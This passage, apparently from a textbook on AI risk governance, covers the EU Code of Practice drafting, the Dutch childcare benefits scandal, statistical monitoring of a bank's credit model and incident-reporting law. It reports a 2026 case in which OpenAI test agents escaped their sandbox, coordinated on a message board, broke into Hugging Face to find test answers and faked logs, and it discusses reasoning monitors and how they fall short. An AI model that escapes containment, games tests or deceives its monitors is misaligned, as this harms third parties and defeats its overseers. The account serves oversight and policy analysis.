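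### Who drafted the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI had an unusually open drafting process. It began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, civil society groups, academics and copyright holders. Independent experts led four working groups, and participants commented on three drafts before the final text appeared in July 2025.

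But participants did not have equal access. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, complained in 2025 that civil society groups mostly attended large online meetings where they had little chance to speak. The Commission had a reason to hold the workshops, since developers would have to follow the Code and knew which tests were feasible. That justifies consulting developers about feasibility, but it does not give them a better claim than other participants to decide which risks matter.

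Early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks, and it is not one of the four risks named in the final Code. Because there is no public record of the workshops, outsiders cannot tell whether they caused this change or which arguments persuaded the drafters. Some experts thought discrimination was better handled when a system is put to a particular use. Companies did not get everything they wanted either, as Meta's refusal to sign shows.

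### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks the claims later. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Until 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials could not see why an application had received a high score.

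The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far too much. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

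The model was only one cause. Politicians had demanded a tough approach to fraud, and the courts long accepted the rule that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake. Officials also selected some families without the model, through investigations of childcare agencies.

Parents had at least three kinds of information that would have mattered:

- **Evidence of ordinary mistakes.** Many had sent the documents the authority requested, or did not know which ones were missing. This would have shown officials that they were counting administrative errors as fraud.
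- **The severity of the harm.** Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. An estimate that counted only the money recovered would have missed this.
- **The pattern across cases.** Parents who compared their experiences could see that many of those affected had a migrant background, which an official with a single file could not.

Parents reported this information through objections, court cases and complaints. In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, and a legal adviser inside the tax authority reached a similar conclusion. The authority did not act on either recommendation at the time. A panel of parents would have helped only if someone had been obliged to answer it and had the power to stop the recoveries.

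Article 27 would cover a similar system once the duty applies in December 2027. The tax authority would have to name the groups at risk and describe its complaints procedure. This might expose the use of nationality, but the authority could complete the form without speaking to any parents.

### Objections to wider participation

Participation takes time, and the delay can harm the people participation is meant to protect. Suppose the bank's present procedure wrongly refuses 6% of creditworthy applicants in the smaller group, while the new model with review would refuse 2%. For each month of discussion, the bank would wrongly refuse 40 more people. It can limit the delay by setting a deadline and consulting while other work continues. It had to postpone the launch anyway to find more test cases, and could have interviewed rejected applicants in the meantime. Large negotiations can also be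 quick. According to IRGC, governments, scientists and industry agreed on the Montreal Protocol only two years after the discovery that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer.

Organised interests can also dominate an open process, because companies can pay staff to attend every meeting and read every draft. Excluding them would lose technical knowledge, so it is better to pay other participants for their time, select some of them at random and publish a record of all meetings. None of this helps if the organisers choose the questions. *The urban right to AI* observes that organisations can adopt whatever input they like and keep control of the agenda.

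Because of that problem, some critics see most participation as tokenistic. *The Right to AI* notes that late consultation often feels this way because people can no longer influence the basic design. An organisation can reduce this danger by stating at the start what can still change and by giving reasoned replies to the main suggestions. If it has already decided everything, it should inform people rather than pretend to consult them.

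People can often take part in decisions about risk without seeing trade secrets, personal data or dangerous information, which companies may object to revealing. Applicants can discuss how many wrongful refusals are tolerable without the bank's source code, and the public can judge how much risk of an attack to accept without instructions for a weapon. Where details matter, a few representatives can examine them in confidence.

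Scale is the hardest problem, because a frontier model can affect people in almost every country and no assembly can include them all. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Organisers can recruit more people from the groups most at risk, and deployers can consult locally about particular uses.

AI agents could also stand in for people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compares direct discussion, in which a person and AI agents write a policy together, with processes in which AI agents interview the person and then take over. Participants were asked whether they had influence over the outcome. Such agents could make large consultations cheaper, but people may feel they had influence without having changed the policy, and an agent cannot report experiences that its interview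 did not cover.

Nobody can ask future people about their concerns. A government can appoint an official to speak for them, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner, but the official has to guess what they will want. Their interest in keeping options open is easier to predict, so decision-makers should at least record which effects of a decision would be irreversible.

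## Long-term monitoring: learning from systems in use

The bank approved its credit model on evidence from 500 past borrowers in the smaller group and from a trial of its loan officers' reviews. That evidence covers one version of the model, one set of borrowers and one group of officers. All three will change, so the bank must keep checking whether it still wrongly refuses only about 2% of creditworthy applicants in the smaller group.

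### Why an assessment expires

Even a correct assessment can go out of date. A recession may bring in applicants with irregular incomes, who were rare in the training data. Once applicants learn that hidden text on a payslip can raise their reported income, some will use it. The supplier may deliver a new version of the model that is better on average but worse for the smaller group. Another company may replace the payslip reader while the credit model stays the same.

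Safeguards can weaken too, which is easy to miss. The bank's officers check about 2,190 refusals a month, and more than nine in ten of those refusals are correct. After a few months, officers may start to confirm them out of habit. If they reversed only 20% of the wrongful refusals instead of 60%, the rate after review would be:

5% × (1 − 0.2) = 4%

The bank would then wrongly refuse twice as many people as it expected. Someone who monitored only the model would see nothing unusual, because the model had not changed.

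General-purpose models change after release because customers connect them to email, payment systems and other software that the developer never tested them with. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because models now recognise tests more often, as Bengio and colleagues found.

### The monitoring loop at the bank

Monitoring is a loop in which the bank chooses indicators, samples its decisions, compares the results with an alarm level, investigates any alarm, acts on what it finds and updates the risk register.

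Repayment records and complaints are poor indicators of wrongful refusals. Repayment records leave out everyone the bank refused, and complaints leave out applicants who stay silent. If 5% of wrongly refused applicants complained, a rise from 20 to 40 wrongful refusals a month would produce only one more complaint a month. The bank therefore has to look for wrongful refusals directly.

**Sampling.** Each month, the bank draws random applications from the smaller group, both approved and refused. Experienced officers review the files without seeing the model's score or the original decision, and judge who was creditworthy. They stop when they have found 200 creditworthy applicants, which takes about 250 files if 80% of applicants would repay. The bank then counts how many of the 200 it had refused.

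These auditors can be wrong too, and they may share the prejudices of the officers they check. Lending to a random sample tests their judgement, but repayment takes a year or more to observe, so the audit gives an earlier warning.

**The alarm level.** At the expected rate of 2%, the audit should find four wrongful refusals on average, but it will find more in some months by chance. The bank sets its alarm at eight. The Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of infrequent events, gives the probability of finding exactly k cases when the average is λ:

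P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The chance of an alarm in a given month is 1 minus the probability of seven or fewer cases. With an average of four cases, that chance is about 5%. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the average becomes eight and the chance rises to about 55%. The chance of at least one alarm within three months is then 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%.

| Alarm level | False alarm in a month (true rate 2%) | Alarm in a month (true rate 4%) | Alarm within three months (true rate 4%) |
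|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 69% | 97% |
| 8 | 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 28% | 63% |

If the rate of wrongful refusals doubles, the bank takes a little under two months on average to reach an alarm level of eight, and in that time it wrongly refuses about 37 more people than it expected. A lower level would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and even at eight, the bank has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A larger sample would detect a doubling sooner. With 400 creditworthy applicants and an alarm level of 13, the bank would detect a doubling in 81% of months and have false alarms in 6%, but the audit would cost twice as much.

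Although the alarm is good at catching sudden changes, it is poor at showing that the bank is within its tolerance of 3%. The bank expects four wrongful refusals among 200 people, but the upper limit of that estimate is about 5%, so it has to combine several audits to apply its cautious rule. After six months at the expected rate, it would have 24 wrongful refusals among 1,200 people, and the upper limit would be just under 3%.

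Suppose the auditors find nine wrongful refusals in the fifth month. The risk team rechecks the nine files, asks the supplier about updates and compares recent applicants with earlier ones, but finds nothing unusual. It then checks the past borrowers' files it had mixed into the officers' queue. Officers now approve only 20% of these files, because a manager has told them to spend no more than two minutes on each file.

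A rate of about 4% is above the tolerance, so the register requires the bank to suspend the model. The bank should also audit the old procedure, which makes mistakes too. It also owes something to the people it has already refused, so it can re-examine the smaller group's roughly 580 refusals from the past two months and invite the creditworthy applicants to apply again.

| Field | Entry after the alarm |
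|---|---|
| Audit result | 9 wrongful refusals among 200 creditworthy applicants |
| Cause | Officers reverse 20% of wrongful refusals instead of 60%, after a two-minute limit on reviews |
| Action | Suspend the model; remove the limit; re-examine two months of refusals |
| Condition for restarting | Officers reverse at least 60% in a new test |
| New indicator | Average time that officers spend on a file |
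| Owner | Head of consumer lending |

Random samples can catch errors that happen every month, but they usually miss rare and severe events. An Anthropic representative told California legislators that the company had searched 141,000 of its own test logs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, hearing transcript, 2026). If each case appeared in one log, a random sample of 1,000 logs would have had a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic found the cases because an incident at OpenAI had prompted it to search all the logs.

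### How OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

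OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an attack that gained access to 41 production servers, four private code repositories and limited internal data. No person directed it. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 AI agents (copies of models working on separate tasks) found an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
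|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Tests continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
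| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test |
| July 20 | The two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
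| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | Hugging Face and OpenAI continued to investigate |

#### Detection and notification

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to detect and disclose the attack. It did not yet know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the break-in began and concerned activity inside OpenAI. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later.

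Hugging Face also had trouble investigating because commercial AI providers' guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI. It instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct about 17,600 events. Hugging Face ran the model on its own hardware, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

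OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

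More alerts alone might not have helped. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, staff had an alert, knew which test had caused it and saw that agents were using the message board, but no rule required them to stop. The knowledge gained in May had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage, so they repaired the service without recognising a wider loss of control.

#### Disclosure and changes

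OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, along with a shorter account that differs slightly on responsibility. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a failure rather than a missed opportunity.

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only June 26 to July 13 and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. It therefore did not cover the May warning or the July 19 alert. In an August 10 letter, members of Congress criticised OpenAI for failing to detect the incident for several days and noted that it had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). California's attorney general has announced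 an investigation.

OpenAI made several changes:

- It stopped all use of the research model and locked away its weights.
- It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
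- It is writing clearer rules on who must hear about misbehaving models, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.
- It is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

The last change addresses a cause of the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The number of agents still working on apparently impossible tasks might therefore have been a useful risk indicator.

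The 30-minute rule reverses the decision of June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, but these will do far less harm than another break-in would. However, it covers only the most severe alerts, and a message board might not have seemed severe in May.

### What companies must report

OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. At the August hearing, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

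AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The fourth requires no harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

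Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the Hugging Face incident met all parts of that last definition. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and it was hard to show that the incident had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena point out that, before reporting an incident under it, companies must establish facts that only an investigation could reveal.

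The METR and Redwood investigation later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it easier to argue that there was deception, but the finding came after the state official had spoken. The delay shows why a law should require a short early notice, followed by a fuller report once the facts are clearer.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan how they will collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI have a separate reporting schedule.

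| | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Providers of high-risk systems | Companies that signed the safety chapter |
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
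| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 15 days after learning of the incident | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour deadline, a suitable authority such as the police | National supervisory authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
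| Next steps | The office reviews the report and may pass it to other public bodies | The provider investigates; the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days | The company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The EU's definitions are broader, particularly for ordinary harms. If the bank's unequal refusals broke discrimination law, they could count as a breach of fundamental rights. The bank would then have to inform the software company that supplied the model, and the company would have to report the incident. SB 53 would not cover such a case. But a bank that finds nine wrongful refusals in an audit may not know whether it has broken the law, so it could easily decide it has nothing to report.

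The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches suits an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than any provision in SB 53. It is less clear how far the Code applies when the model responsible is an internal prototype. Arnold and Llerena want incident laws to cover such models explicitly, because companies often use their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards.

A report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. SB 53 requires little more than the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena propose letting authorities investigate and demand further details, such as how long the company took to notice the incident and whether it had seen earlier warnings. Those two questions would have revealed the most important facts in OpenAI's case.

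California could amend its definition of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The governor's office says the law was designed to be updated, but the required annual review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of an incident.

### What public incident databases can show

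No public figures exist yet on how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. According to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027. It will contain only anonymised totals, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. A low total could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the law's definition or that companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

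For now, outsiders depend mostly on databases compiled from news stories and public submissions. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions and group reports about the same event. The database listed 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index.

Counts of reported AI incidents do not measure how dangerous AI is. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company, a strange event or a harm in an English-speaking country, and they rarely report that a bank has wrongly refused someone a loan. Incident databases also don't record how much AI is used. If reported incidents rose by 50% while the use of AI doubled, the number of reported incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter.

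Classification adds further uncertainty. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news reports. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the incident as a disruption of critical infrastructure, one of the most serious categories in EU law. California concluded that the same incident did not need reporting. The entry also names only GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI later attributed most of the activity to another model. A permanent record based on early news stories is unreliable unless someone updates it.

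Databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than how often it does. The bank's risk team could search one for lending errors at other companies and add them to its list of scenarios. A developer could look for causes that recur across incidents, such as a test environment with accidental internet access.

### Near misses and under-reporting

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than accidents and often have the same causes, so organisations can learn from them without the harm of an accident. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June were near misses for Hugging Face. At the bank, a near miss might be a misread payslip that an officer corrects before it leads to a wrongly refused loan.

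Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about such events, because disclosure can attract lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. Arnold and Llerena note that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. Some incidents become public only through the press. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which AI agents hijacked a German website.

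Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots and other aviation staff. NASA does not punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

A similar system for AI could let companies and their staff report near misses confidentially to a technical body, which would publish the lessons without names. Its protections for those who report should not cover deliberate violations or incidents that harm others, since companies could then use a report to escape responsibility. Anonymity is also harder to preserve with a dozen frontier developers than with hundreds of thousands of pilots, because readers might recognise the company from the type of test or model.

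Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of them, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Privacy and cost

To compare groups, the bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to. This may be sensitive information it would not otherwise hold. It can store the information separately from the loan files, give only the auditors access and delete it when they finish. If the bank collected nothing, it would protect applicants' privacy but could not find out whether it was treating them unequally.

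Developers of general-purpose models face a larger version of this problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. A developer can scan conversations with automated filters and let staff read only the flagged ones, but even accurate filters flag many innocent people. Suppose that 10 of 10 million daily conversations are dangerous and that a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would have to read about 1,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. A second automated check could reduce that number, and the developer could limit staff to reading the flagged passage.

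Incident reports can also expose secrets. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers and the public to a portal for confidential reports. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but a vulnerability in widely used software may threaten many other organisations, which need to hear about it quickly. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose letting governments warn vulnerable companies.

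One full-time employee could do the bank's audit, since 250 files would take 125 hours a month if each takes half an hour. A small lender with 500 applications a month would have to review half of them to audit as many files. Small lenders that use the same model could instead pool their results through its supplier, which would also reveal problems that no single lender has enough cases to detect.

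For frontier AI developers, the main burden of responding to a risk is delay. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold into late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also delayed its Astra model. If OpenAI had acted on the warning in June, it would have had to pause only one test.

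### Who monitors models with public weights

A developer that offers a model through its own service can see how people use it, block an account or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it receives no usage data from people who run the model on their own computers, and it cannot recall the copies.

Several parties can share the work of monitoring a model whose weights are public. Deployers can monitor their own uses. Platforms that host models can watch for modified versions built for crime and remove them, although copies will survive elsewhere. Cloud companies can respond to evidence that a customer is running an attack. Public institutes can test new versions as they appear, and the developer can collect reports from users and warn them about flaws. The EU applies its incident-reporting duties to the most capable general-purpose models even if their weights are public, but developers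 can report only the incidents they learn about.

None of these parties sees when someone privately runs a model with bad intentions. Defenders will usually notice only the effects, such as an attack on their systems, and may never find out which model was used. Public weights also help with monitoring, because outside researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. Hugging Face's investigators relied on a model with public weights when commercial models did not meet their needs.

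Developers need stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model's weights than before offering the model as a service, because they cannot reverse the release. Incidents with closed models can supply some of that evidence. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have abilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face attack soon. Other organisations can use a detailed incident report to repair their systems before then, and the sooner it is published, the more time they have.
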